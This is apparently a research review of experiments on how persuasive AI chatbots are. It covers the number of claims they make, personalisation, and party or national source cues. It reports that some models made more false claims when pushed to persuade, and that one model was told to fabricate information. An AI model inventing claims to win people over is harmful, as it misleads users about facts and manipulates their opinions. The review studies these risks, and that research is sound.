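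The models were more persuasive than every group of people they were compared with. They beat members of the public by 8.2pp, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6pp and professional canvassers by 5.9pp. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6pp, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

In the second study, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, and could look up what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching raised the number of claims they made by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to between 4 and 5. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0pp, which is not distinguishable from zero.

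The same study also made some of the models write messages about as long as a debater's and wait about as long before sending them. Without these constraints, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second.

| | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Claims per conversation | How far the ordinary AI was ahead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |
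| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4 to 5 (implied) | 4.1 |

The constraint removed the AI's whole advantage over the coached debaters. The difference between them was 0.0pp (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Participants also rated the constrained AI about 12 points lower, out of 100, for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned from it. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by about half as much. If the ordinary AI had won mainly through warmth or rapport, one would expect these last two ratings to have fallen more than the others.

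Across 13 human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues used the logarithm of the number of claims, which assumes that each doubling adds the same amount of persuasion, so going from 5 claims to 10 would add as much as going from 20 to 40.

Still, the constraint reduced words, speed and claims at the same time, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of claims. When a statistical model included both the number of claims and the number of words, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. This is slight evidence against the idea that messages persuade people simply by being long, but claims and words usually rise together, so their effects are hard to separate.

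The number of claims alone does not seem to explain the results in the table. The constrained AI made about seven more claims per conversation than the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. At 0.30pp per claim, it should have been about 2.2pp ahead, which is outside the interval. Either the debaters chose better claims or they also persuaded people in some other way. Appeals to values may be part of the explanation, but the evidence is thin. In 71% of human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

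### False claims work about as well as true ones

The evidence suggests that true claims are no more persuasive than false ones, at least within a single conversation. We might expect otherwise if information persuades by giving people good reasons.

Claims in the *Science* study had an average accuracy of 77 out of 100, and 81% scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate. But the information prompt made the most persuasive models less accurate. With it, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. For GPT-4.5 in the third experiment, the figure fell from 82% to 72%. This may be because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of accurate ones.

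This raises the possibility that the false claims persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues tested it by telling one model to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect was 0.73 percentage points lower than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In a broader analysis, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive in any of the three experiments. Similarly, in the American election experiment, the pro-Trump models' claims scored 22.5 points lower for accuracy than the pro-Harris models' claims, and the pro-Trump models were no more persuasive.

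Making inaccurate claims gave models no advantage and little disadvantage. In the expert comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion. The number of accurate claims alone explained 75% of the variation between conditions, compared with 89% for the number of all claims. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

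### Why would more claims persuade?

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations and say that their data can't distinguish between them.

The first explanation is that each claim adds a reason. A nurse who learns that the remaining hospital is forty minutes away has a reason to oppose the closure, and learning that it has no spare beds adds another. This explanation is the most flattering to the people persuaded, because it would mean they were responding sensibly to evidence. It is compatible with the findings on false claims, since someone who believes a false claim can still reason well from it.

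The second explanation is that most claims have no effect on a particular listener, but a longer list is more likely to include one that does. If each claim has a 5% chance of having an effect, the chance that at least one of *n* claims does is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 19% for 4 claims, 46% for 12 and 85% for 37. This would explain why extra claims seem to add less as the number grows. The first explanation could also account for that, because a model presumably uses its best arguments early and people can only take in so much.

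On the third explanation, people treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. They don't need to weigh or even remember the individual claims, only to notice that the model has an answer to everything. This fits the finding that false claims work about as well as true ones. A nurse who reasons this way could be persuaded by thirty facts about the history of St Mary's.

If the third explanation is right, identity appeals and information both work as shortcuts, so the contrast between them is not one between bias and reason. Thinking "there are so many facts on this side" or "so many people like me are on this side" lets someone reach a conclusion without examining the issue. Both shortcuts can be reasonable, because true positions often do have more evidence behind them and similar people often do have relevant experience, but both are easy to exploit. The experiments would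 then show that one shortcut works better than the other when a chatbot uses it, which is less comforting than the conclusion that people respond to evidence.

How long the AI's effect lasted counts mildly against the third explanation. Psychologists have found that opinions people form without much thought tend to fade faster. If people had used a shortcut with the AI but not with the human persuaders, the AI's effect should have faded faster. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9pp to 1.9pp and the human persuaders' from 7.3pp to 0.4pp, so the AI had kept 14% of its effect and the humans 5%. But these shares are imprecise, because the remaining human effect was indistinguishable from zero. People may also have used the same shortcut with the human persuaders.

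Researchers could test this better by giving two groups the same number of claims but making half of one group's claims true but irrelevant. If irrelevant claims persuade as well as relevant ones, people are responding to quantity. Researchers could also ask participants afterwards which claim changed their mind, although people can't always tell.

### How much is left for identity?

Value-framed conversations usually contain fewer claims than fact-heavy ones, so a fair comparison has to adjust for the number of claims. The 0.30 slope allows a rough adjustment.

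Suppose researchers randomly assign people to one of two models that argue against closing St Mary's. The numbers are invented. The first model uses mainly facts, makes 16 claims per conversation and has a persuasive effect of 11pp. The second appeals mainly to loyalty to the town, makes 4 claims and has an effect of 8pp. The first model's effect is 3pp larger, so facts seem to be more persuasive than appeals to values.

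But the information-only model also made 12 more claims. At 0.30pp per claim, it should have been ahead by 3.6pp, but it was ahead by only 3pp. The value-framed model therefore did 0.6pp better than the difference in claims would predict. At most, that 0.6pp can be credited to the appeal to loyalty, and it favors the value-framed model, unlike the original comparison.

The remainder is sensitive to how much a claim is worth. The table shows it recalculated with both ends of the slope's interval and with two values derived from the constrained AI. Cutting the AI from 37 claims to 12 reduced its effect by 4.2pp. If the whole reduction was due to the fewer claims, each claim was worth about 0.17pp if the relationship is linear, or each doubling of claims was worth about 2.6pp if it is logarithmic.

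| Assumed value of claims | Lead that 12 extra claims predict (pp) | Remainder for the value framing (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30pp each | 3.6 | +0.6 |
| 0.23pp each | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.38pp each | 4.6 | +1.6 |
| 0.17pp each | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 2.6pp per doubling | 5.2 | +2.2 |

Depending on the assumption, the appeal to loyalty helps by 2.2pp, harms by 1.0pp or has roughly no effect. The most important assumption is how much persuasion each additional claim adds. If the first few claims add much more than later ones, a value-framed conversation with only 4 claims is missing the most useful ones, and the appeal to values must have had a larger effect to compensate.

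The calculation also assumes that the slope is causal, which the experiments haven't established. If the information prompt persuades partly by making a model sound confident or expert, 0.30pp is too high an estimate of each claim's effect. The calculation further assumes that claims are equally good in both conversations. A model that makes only 4 may choose the best 4, and some of the remainder would then come from that selection rather than from loyalty. The remainder also includes every other difference between the conversations, such as tone, length and how many questions the model asked, so treating it all as the effect of identity probably overstates that effect.

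This method can make appeals to values in the same conversations look harmful or slightly helpful, depending on which prompt they are compared with. In the third experiment of the *Science* study, models with the moral reframing prompt made about 2 claims per conversation and were 1.8pp less persuasive than models with the basic prompt, which made about 4. The slope predicts a loss of only 0.6pp, so moral reframing did 1.2pp worse than its number of claims would suggest. Moral reframing was also 3.0pp less persuasive than the debate prompt, which produced about 13 claims, but the slope predicts a loss of 3.3pp, so in this comparison it did 0.3pp better than predicted.

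## Does tailoring a message to someone's identity add anything?

Tailoring seems to add a little. In the *Science* study, the largest test, models without personal data about the listener moved opinions by 8.5 percentage points, and models with it moved them by 0.43 points more. That gain may not come from identity, because the data included people's own reasons for their opinions. Smaller studies have found anything from no benefit to a very large one. The best-known large figure, an 81.2% rise in the odds of persuading someone, comes from comparing a model that had personal data with human opponents, not with the same model without the data.

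### Three ways to use personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues randomised whether the AI had personal data, and they tried three ways of using it.

In the first experiment, they added the participant's initial rating and written reasons to the model's instructions.

The second experiment also used fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, in this case about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In roughly half of them, the persuader had data about the participant, so the model could learn from successful conversations of that kind.

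The third method, used in the second and third experiments, was a personalised reward model that took the participant's data into account when choosing among candidate replies.

The article lists nine further items of data for fine-tuning and the reward model: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in one's opinion and how much the issue matters to the participant. Only the first five are very informative about which groups someone belongs to. The supplement's account of fine-tuning mentions only ratings and reasons, so the fine-tuned models may have been trained on less data than the article lists.

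The table shows how much personalisation added in each part of the study. "Researcher-tuned" models are open-source models that the team trained to hold conversations. "Developer-tuned" models, such as GPT-4o, are models that their developers had already trained to do so.

| Experiment and models | Extra training for persuasion | Gain from personalisation (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, conversation 1, researcher-tuned | None | +0.06 | −0.54 to 0.66 |
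| First, conversation 1, developer-tuned | None | −0.06 | −0.77 to 0.65 |
| First, conversation 2, GPT-4o | None | +0.62 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| Second, researcher-tuned | None | +0.25 | −0.43 to 0.93 |
| Second, researcher-tuned | Fine-tuning | +0.02 | −0.81 to 0.85 |
| Second, researcher-tuned | Reward model | +0.89 | 0.02 to 1.77 |
| Second, researcher-tuned | Both | +0.94 | 0.06 to 1.81 |
| Second, developer-tuned | None | −0.20 | −1.55 to 1.16 |
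| Second, developer-tuned | Reward model | +0.78 | −0.60 to 2.17 |
| Third, developer-tuned | None | +0.77 | 0.12 to 1.42 |
| Third, developer-tuned | Reward model | +0.35 | −0.32 to 1.01 |

The average, weighted by precision, is 0.43pp, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The effect is real but only about 5% of what the models achieved without the data. No estimate exceeds 1pp, although several intervals extend beyond it. The intervals overlap too much for the table to show which method is best.

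### Identity or the listener's own reasons?

Suppose a nurse rates the closure of St Mary's at 70 out of 100 and writes, "One modern hospital would be safer than two old ones." A model given this answer can focus on the evidence about safety. That would tailor the message to her reasoning rather than to her being a nurse, so any gain in persuasion would come from better-chosen information.

The first experiment gave models only this kind of data, and its results suggest that identity traits weren't needed. Averaging its three estimates in the same way gives a gain of 0.36pp. The average is 0.49pp for the other two experiments, where the data could also include traits such as party and age. The difference of 0.13pp has an interval from −0.29 to 0.55, so the traits may have added nothing. The comparison is rough because the experiments also used different models and methods, but it gives no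 sign of a large benefit from knowing someone's identity traits.

One reason to expect small gains is that tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose one argument against the closure moves nurses by 10 points and accountants by 8, while another moves nurses by 9 and accountants by 7. The campaign should use the first argument for everyone, so knowing people's jobs doesn't help. If the second argument moved accountants by 9 instead, using it for them would gain 1 point per accountant, or half a point on average across equal numbers of nurses and accountants. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their result as support for theories in which people differ only slightly in what persuades them.

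### Earlier results pointed both ways

Researchers have disagreed about this since 2024. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested microtargeting, which means tailoring political messages to individuals or narrow groups. They gave participants' data to GPT-4, which wrote each person a political message on the spot. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were not significantly more persuasive than untargeted ones.

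Two psychologists, Teeny and Matz, cautioned against treating this result as proof that AI can't make personalised persuasion work. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tested only one model, one style of prompt and demographic traits, and they expected later experiments to find some benefit.

Other work from that year was more favourable to tailoring. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, ran four studies of political adverts tailored to personality. Adverts that fitted the reader's openness to new experiences persuaded more than adverts that clashed with it. Matz and colleagues ran seven experiments on consumer products, politics and health. They found that personalised messages were more persuasive than generic ones, especially when they fitted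 readers' extraversion or openness, and sometimes raised the price people would pay. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) summarises both sets of studies.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. Hackenburg and Margetts tailored messages to demographic traits and compared them with an untargeted message. Simchon and colleagues tailored messages to personality. Xu and colleagues describe a comparison between a matched advert and a mismatched one. Much of that gap may come from the mismatched advert being less persuasive, as in Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues' experiment.

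Lisa Argyle and colleagues then tested both tailoring and conversation in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (*PNAS*, 2025). In two survey experiments, an AI argued against participants' views with a generic message, with a message customised to their traits and beliefs, or in conversation. Every version changed attitudes, but neither customisation nor conversation did much better than a single generic message. In the larger *Science* study, however, conversations with GPT-4o were 2.94pp more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 3.60pp. Hackenburg and colleagues contrast this with smaller studies, including Argyle's. If those experiments missed an advantage of around 3pp, they could easily have missed a gain from customisation of less than half a percentage point.

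### What the 81.2% figure compares

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found the largest reported gain from tailoring. In the study, 900 people took part in 600 online debates on American political and social questions, such as whether students should wear uniforms. Software assigned each participant a side, which might not have been their own, and paired them with either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after about ten minutes of debate.

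Salvi and colleagues report their results as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Their baseline is a human opponent without personal data.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
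| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% therefore combines the effects of replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 personal data. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 isolates the effect of the data and gives about 1.49, so personal data raised GPT-4's odds by roughly 49%.

The original article described this gain as statistically significant (p = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) published an *Author Correction* because that p-value came from a calculation error. The correct p-value is 0.07, and the interval for the 48.7% gain runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data are compatible with both no benefit and more than a doubling of the odds. Salvi and colleagues now write that this comparison alone can't establish that personalisation gives GPT-4 an extra advantage.

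Some later papers describe the result incorrectly. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared a month after the correction, presents the 81.2% as a comparison with a persuader that lacks personal data, and calls the role of personalisation "decisive". On that basis, its own experiment personalised every persuasive message, so it has no generic version to compare them with. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates of how models compare with human persuaders, but only one involved personalisation, and it came from Salvi's experiment, so the meta-analysis can't settle the matter either.

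Even if the gain is real, open appeals to identity probably didn't produce it. Salvi and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per stage and not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first, so it had little opportunity to write a line such as "As a nurse, you'll see this differently." They also analysed the debates' language and found that GPT-4 wrote in much the same way with and without the data, relying heavily on logic and facts. Human debaters appealed more to similarity. If the data helped GPT-4, it may have done so by informing its choice of argument.

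The debate format also complicates the result. Participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue, except when their opponent was GPT-4 with personal data. Defending a position can strengthen belief in it, so the experiment partly measures how well each opponent counteracted the participant's own arguments. This kind of self-persuasion seldom arises in ordinary chats with a model.

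### Donation appeals

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) used a better baseline, because it compared messages tailored to the reader with both generic messages and messages tailored to a contrasting profile. American participants saw six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer research charities. They could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three had one generic post, one written for the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and one written for a contrasting profile. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post aimed at young, non-religious, left-leaning women.

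In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalised posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones, and falsely personalised posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, personalised posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely personalised ones. True personalisation therefore added about a quarter of a cent per post, while false personalisation made almost no difference.

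The gain in the second experiment may have come from the human posts, which were new, rather than from the GPT-4.5 posts, which were reused from the first. In the first experiment, students and graduates trained in behavioural science wrote the human posts for profiles they were given. In the second, members of the public wrote them, and their personalised posts were for people like themselves. The size of the gain did not differ significantly between human and AI posts, so we can't tell from the donations which posts were responsible.

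Participants' ratings are more informative about the model. On a scale from 1 to 7, people in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's personalised posts 4.93 for persuasiveness, its generic posts 4.94 and its falsely personalised posts 4.55. Matching the reader's profile therefore didn't raise ratings, but contradicting it lowered them by about 0.4 points. The first experiment's ratings show the same pattern. Without the generic posts for comparison, the harm from false personalisation would have looked like a clear benefit of accurate personalisation.

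### Keeping the content fixed

Xu and colleagues suggest that tailoring often fails because a model may leave out the best argument when it adapts a message to the reader. Their three studies involved 618 people. In the first, GPT-4 wrote advertisements for a smartwatch and for flu vaccination, aimed at people high or low in openness or in conscientiousness. The 189 Chinese participants in the analysis compared the two versions of each message and completed a personality test.

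Only one of the four combinations produced the expected match. Conscientious people had a stronger preference than less conscientious people for the vaccine message written for the conscientious. The other combinations may have failed because the messages also differed in how much information they gave. For the smartwatch, the version for people low in openness mentioned health data, calls and payments, while the version for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said much less about what it does.

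In the second study, the researchers told the model which core features every version had to include and let only the style vary. Matching then worked for several traits and topics. This design is close to the D − B comparison from the start of the report, because it varies the appeal while keeping the information roughly constant. The result suggests that tailoring can make a message more persuasive when it doesn't displace content, which would also help explain why moral reframing did poorly in the *Science* study.

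These studies offer only limited evidence about identity appeals. Personality isn't group membership, so they don't test in-group signalling. The first study also had no neutral message, so a preference for the matched version could again reflect dislike of the other one. Its participants judged which message was more persuasive, which doesn't show that either message changed their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats judged persuasiveness and actual persuasion as separate outcomes, and cites experiments in which a chatbot's style changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations.

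Xu and colleagues also found that some styles suit a topic whoever the reader is. For example, most people preferred the down-to-earth vaccine message, including those high in openness. A campaign that tested this message only on down-to-earth people would see it succeed and might wrongly conclude that it worked because it matched their personality.

### Why a few hundred people are not enough

Sample size alone could produce much of the disagreement. In the *Science* study, participants' final opinions had a standard deviation of about 16 points after adjustment for their first rating. This figure is derived from the GPT-4o estimate in the first experiment, which had a standard error of 0.20 percentage points with about 25,650 conversations.

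Suppose a study compares a personalised and a generic model with 150 people in each group, the number who debated each version of GPT-4 in Salvi's experiment. The standard error of the difference is

16 × √(2/150) ≈ 1.85pp.

The margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 3.6 percentage points either way. If the true gain is 0.43 points, most studies of this size will find no statistically significant effect, and roughly four in ten will produce a negative estimate, making personalisation appear to reduce the model's persuasiveness.

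| People in each group | Margin of error (pp) | Chance of detecting a true gain of 0.43pp |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | ±3.6 | 6% |
| 300 | ±2.6 | 6% |
| 1,000 | ±1.4 | 9% |
| 5,000 | ±0.6 | 27% |
| 21,700 | ±0.3 | 80% |

A study has a 5% chance of a "significant" result even when there is no effect, so 6% power is barely better than no information. Reaching the usual target of 80% power requires about 43,000 people in total. The *Science* study reached the necessary precision by pooling more than 91,000 conversations.

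Small studies can also greatly overestimate the gain from personalisation. With 150 people in each group, an estimate must exceed 3.6pp to be significant, more than eight times the true gain. About a quarter of the significant results would be in the wrong direction. If researchers and journals prefer significant findings, the published gains will look much larger than the real ones.

These calculations assume that opinions are measured on a 0 to 100 scale, that each person sees one version, and that the true gain is the same in every setting. Caffier and colleagues could detect smaller differences than their sample size suggests because each participant responded to all six posts. Salvi's result could reflect a larger gain in short debates, but the experiment was too small to distinguish this from chance.

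### When tailoring might matter more

Prior data about a person should be less useful in a conversation than in a single message, because a model can ask about their views and adjust as it goes. The generic model in the *Science* study could therefore have been partly tailoring its replies by the second or third turn. This can't explain all the conflicting results, since Hackenburg and Margetts found no significant gain from tailoring single messages, where prior data should help most.

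The benefit of tailoring also depends on whether the model has been given a trait or has to guess it. Suppose a correct guess adds 0.4pp to a message's effect and a wrong one subtracts 1.2pp (invented numbers). Tailoring then helps on average only if the model is right more than three-quarters of the time. The false profiles in the donation experiments were unusually bad guesses, because they reversed the reader's gender, politics and religiosity together. Getting only one trait wrong would probably reduce the effect by less.

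Tailoring to a trait is most likely to help when the trait bears on the issue. Being a nurse affects how someone will experience a hospital closure and suggests which facts they will find relevant, but it is of little use for tailoring a message about school uniforms. The *Science* study averaged over 707 positions, and a participant's age or party may have been of little use for many of them, so the average of 0.43pp could hide larger gains on a few issues. But on those issues, tailoring is also most likely to work by supplying a good reason, such as how the closure would change staffing on a nurse's ward.

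## Does it matter which group the model seems to belong to?

A model becomes less persuasive when people hear that it is biased against their political party. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans, such a warning cut persuasion by about a quarter. In a smaller study, it made no detectable difference whether people thought the model was American or Chinese. So far, there is no good evidence that appearing to be on the listener's side makes a model more persuasive.

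A source cue changes which group the model seems to belong to, while the experiments in the previous sections changed what the model said. A label doesn't remove facts from the model's replies, so it avoids the main problem with the moral reframing prompt. The conversations can still differ, because people may write different things to a chatbot they distrust and the model responds to what they write.

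The *Science* study and most other large experiments couldn't measure the effect of source cues because they used chatbots with no declared party or nationality. Their results apply to chatbots that most people had little reason to associate with any group.

### A warning that the model is biased against your party

DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited people who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs with GPT-4.1 for three rounds, while the model argued for the economists' view. Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens, chosen at random:

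- a blank waiting screen
- a general notice that developers try to reduce bias in AI systems but that some limitations remain
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party, which could make it subtly biased against the participant's side
- a stronger version of this warning, with facts linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the other party and a photograph of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi

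After the blank screen, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller effect (interval 16% to 40%). The milder warning reduced the effect by 23% (9% to 35%). The stronger warning also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view, from 34.4% to 22.1%.

The general notice made almost no difference, which suggests that mentioning the other party mattered more than mentioning bias. However, the notice also differed from the warnings by including a reassurance that the systems are designed to give balanced answers.

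The 28% figure may be too low because every participant had a conversation with the model, so we can't see how much answers would have changed without one. The researchers selected people for agreeing with a misconception, and some of them would probably have given a lower answer the second time anyway. If this drift accounted for 0.2 (an invented number) of the 1.20 points, the conversation itself would have moved people by 1.0 points, and the stronger warning would have removed 34% of that. The drift shouldn't affect the 0.34-point gap between the two groups, because it should be the same in both.

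### Loyalty or caution?

People who are warned that a model is biased learn that it may be unreliable, as well as which side it favors. A careful person would discount advice from a biased source even if they had no loyalty to either party, so the warning's effect doesn't prove that group identity caused the loss of persuasion.

The warnings still reduced persuasion when DiGiuseppe and Robison accounted for whether the misconception fitted the participant's party. This is hard to explain as careful discounting for bias. For example, a Republican who supports rent control might be warned that ChatGPT leans left, then read its argument against rent control, which is the more right-wing position. Someone correcting only for a left-wing slant should find this argument more convincing, because it goes against the model's supposed bias. The result suggests that people became suspicious of the model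 whichever way it argued.

Another result counts against the loyalty explanation. If people were defending their party, the warnings should have had the largest effect on strong partisans and on people who most dislike the other party. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference for either group, but they designed the study to detect the overall effect, and estimates for smaller groups are less precise.

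In the transcripts, people wrote more and argued back more after the stronger warning, but were not noticeably more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this best fits motivated reasoning, in which partisans look for ways to defend their side. It would also fit people checking a suspect source more thoroughly. The two explanations differ on strong arguments, which a careful checker should still accept but a loyal partisan should resist along with weak ones.

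### An American or a Chinese label

In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst presented GPT-4o to 403 Americans as either DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, or ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese one. The model then argued against each participant's view on whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media makes people stupid.

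Participants moved an average of 10.4 points towards the model's position on a scale from 0 to 100, and the label made no significant difference (p = 0.30). The analysis left out 40 people who failed a memory check on what they had read, so inattention doesn't explain this. The Chinese label did lower participants' trust in the model's intentions and integrity before the conversation, though not in its competence.

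Because the study was small, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst also ran an equivalence test. Unlike an ordinary test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero, an equivalence test checks whether they rule out a difference larger than a chosen size in either direction. The researchers chose 0.28 standard deviations, the smallest difference their study could reliably detect, and the data ruled out a difference that large (p = 0.037).

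The published statistics imply that changes of opinion had a standard deviation of about 17.7 points, so the limit of 0.28 standard deviations is about 5 points. That is nearly half of the average participant's 10.4-point change. The test therefore rules out that the Chinese label halved the model's effect, but not that it reduced the effect by a quarter. An experiment of this size would detect a 28% loss like the one in the bias study, or about 2.9 points, less than 40% of the time.

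The researchers also report a Bayes factor of 12, meaning the data were about 12 times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had one. But the alternative hypothesis gives considerable weight to large effects, so the result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

The transcripts provide a slightly stricter test. GPT-5.5 rated how far each of the participants' 1,209 messages agreed with the statement under discussion, and it wasn't told which label the participant had seen. Between the first and third messages, people moved towards the model's position by almost the same amount under both labels, and the data ruled out a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Only 10 messages disparaged the AI or its origin, and the proportions were similar under both labels. GPT-5.5's agreement ratings correlated only modestly with participants' own reports of how their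 opinions had changed, so they can't settle the question either.

### Why did one cue matter and the other not?

The two studies may not conflict, since the second could easily have missed an effect as large as the first one's. If the difference is real, it could have several causes.

Party may matter more than nationality. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst suggest that China may feel abstract or distant to many Americans, while the other party is a familiar opponent.

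The cues also differed in content. The bias warning was that the model might mislead people on political and economic questions, and it came just before the model discussed one. The national label came with praise for the model as state-of-the-art and a showcase for its country's technology, so a reader could conclude that the Chinese model was foreign but good.

The topics differed too. China would not obviously benefit if Americans changed their minds about domestic surveillance or social media. The label might matter more in a conversation about Taiwan or trade, where people could suspect that the model's answers serve its makers' interests.

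An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the group and the warning independently. Some participants would learn only that a model came from a company whose founders support the other party. Others would read that a Chinese model's training data favoured the Chinese government. If the party label alone had no effect but the warning about China reduced persuasion, suspicion of bias would be the better explanation.

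### When the model argues for the listener's party

A message can favour a group even when the speaker has no declared side. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are persuaded more when a model argues for their own party's side. In the revised version of the study, 1,523 Americans considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For some proposals, they first talked for three minutes with a model that was either told to argue the liberal or conservative side or left to discuss the proposal as it normally would. Participants didn't know which model they were talking to or which way it leaned.

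Aldahoul and colleagues found that persuasion was 6.1 percentage points lower when the model argued against the participant's party, though they had predicted that people would move about equally whichever party's side it argued. This figure refers to the share of people choosing the model's side, not to average movement on a 0 to 100 scale.

This is weak evidence about identity because participants had no information about the speaker's group, and arguments for their own party's position probably fitted what they already believed. The result was also statistically significant only when the researchers combined all the conversations, and not in either type separately after they corrected for multiple tests. Their pilot result was in the opposite direction, and they call the new result a reversal that needs replication.

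The gap was about as large for models that had no instructions to take a side, even though these models had no detectable persuasive effect overall. They may have moved people slightly towards their own party's position and slightly away from the other's, so that the two movements cancelled out. It's also possible that the gap isn't about persuasion.

### When the model claims to belong to the listener's party

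*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of in-group signalling. The researchers asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to describe their position on an issue they cared about, then discuss it with GPT-4.1. In a two-by-two design, they randomised whether the model spoke as a Democrat or a Republican and whether it agreed or disagreed with the participant.

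The study mainly measured how people felt about the two parties, but it also measured whether participants' own positions became more moderate or more extreme. For persuasion, the useful comparison is between the two groups whose chatbot argued against their position. One group heard from a supposed member of their own party and the other from a supposed opponent.

Kim and colleagues publish separate estimates for Democrats and Republicans. An average weighted by group size suggests that the disagreeing chatbot moderated opinions by about 0.7 points more on a 100-point scale when it claimed to belong to the participant's party. The margin of error is roughly plus or minus 2 points, so the result is consistent with no benefit or a modest one. The chatbot had little effect on participants' positions whichever party it claimed, so there was little persuasion for a party label to increase.

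Participants seem to have changed their view of their party instead. Those whose own-party chatbot disagreed with them felt 2.3 points less warm towards the party than those whose own-party chatbot agreed. They also saw its position as 5.4 points further from their own, and 3.9 points of this difference remained when the researchers contacted them again at least four weeks later. They seem more often to have decided that the party was further away than they had thought, although self-categorisation theory suggests that they might have moved towards it.

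The chatbot's claim to belong to the participant's own party was also not very convincing when it disagreed with them. Participants rated it as a less accurate representative of their party than a chatbot that agreed. Only 54% recognised that it mostly disagreed with them, compared with 63% when the disagreeing chatbot claimed to belong to the other party. People who talked to a disagreeing chatbot also trusted AI less afterwards than people whose own-party chatbot agreed with them. This difference was almost twice as large when the disagreeing chatbot claimed to be from their own party as when it claimed to be from the other one.

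This is a problem for any persuader who wants to use in-group signalling. People most need persuading when they disagree, but if their party shares their view, a speaker who argues against it looks like an atypical member. The tactic should work better on issues where the group has no settled position, such as a local hospital closure. However, Kim and colleagues let participants choose their own issues, and many chose heavily partisan ones such as abortion or gun policy.

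A model can also speak for the other party without provoking hostility. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 people talked for ten minutes with GPT-4o, which answered as a typical member of the party they opposed. Afterwards they rated that party 4.3 points warmer on a 0-to-100 scale. But their task was to learn how the other side thinks, and the conversations weren't meant to change their minds about an issue.

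### A loss without a matching gain

As with tailored messages, showing that an own-group cue makes a model more persuasive requires a comparison with a model that has no group cue. None of the three experiments that directly varied the speaker's group compared an own-group cue with no cue.

| Experiment | Other-group cue compared with no cue | Own-group cue compared with no cue | Own-group cue compared with other-group cue |
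|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of party bias | 28% less persuasion with the stronger warning | Not tested | Not tested |
| American or Chinese label | Not tested | Not tested | No detectable difference |
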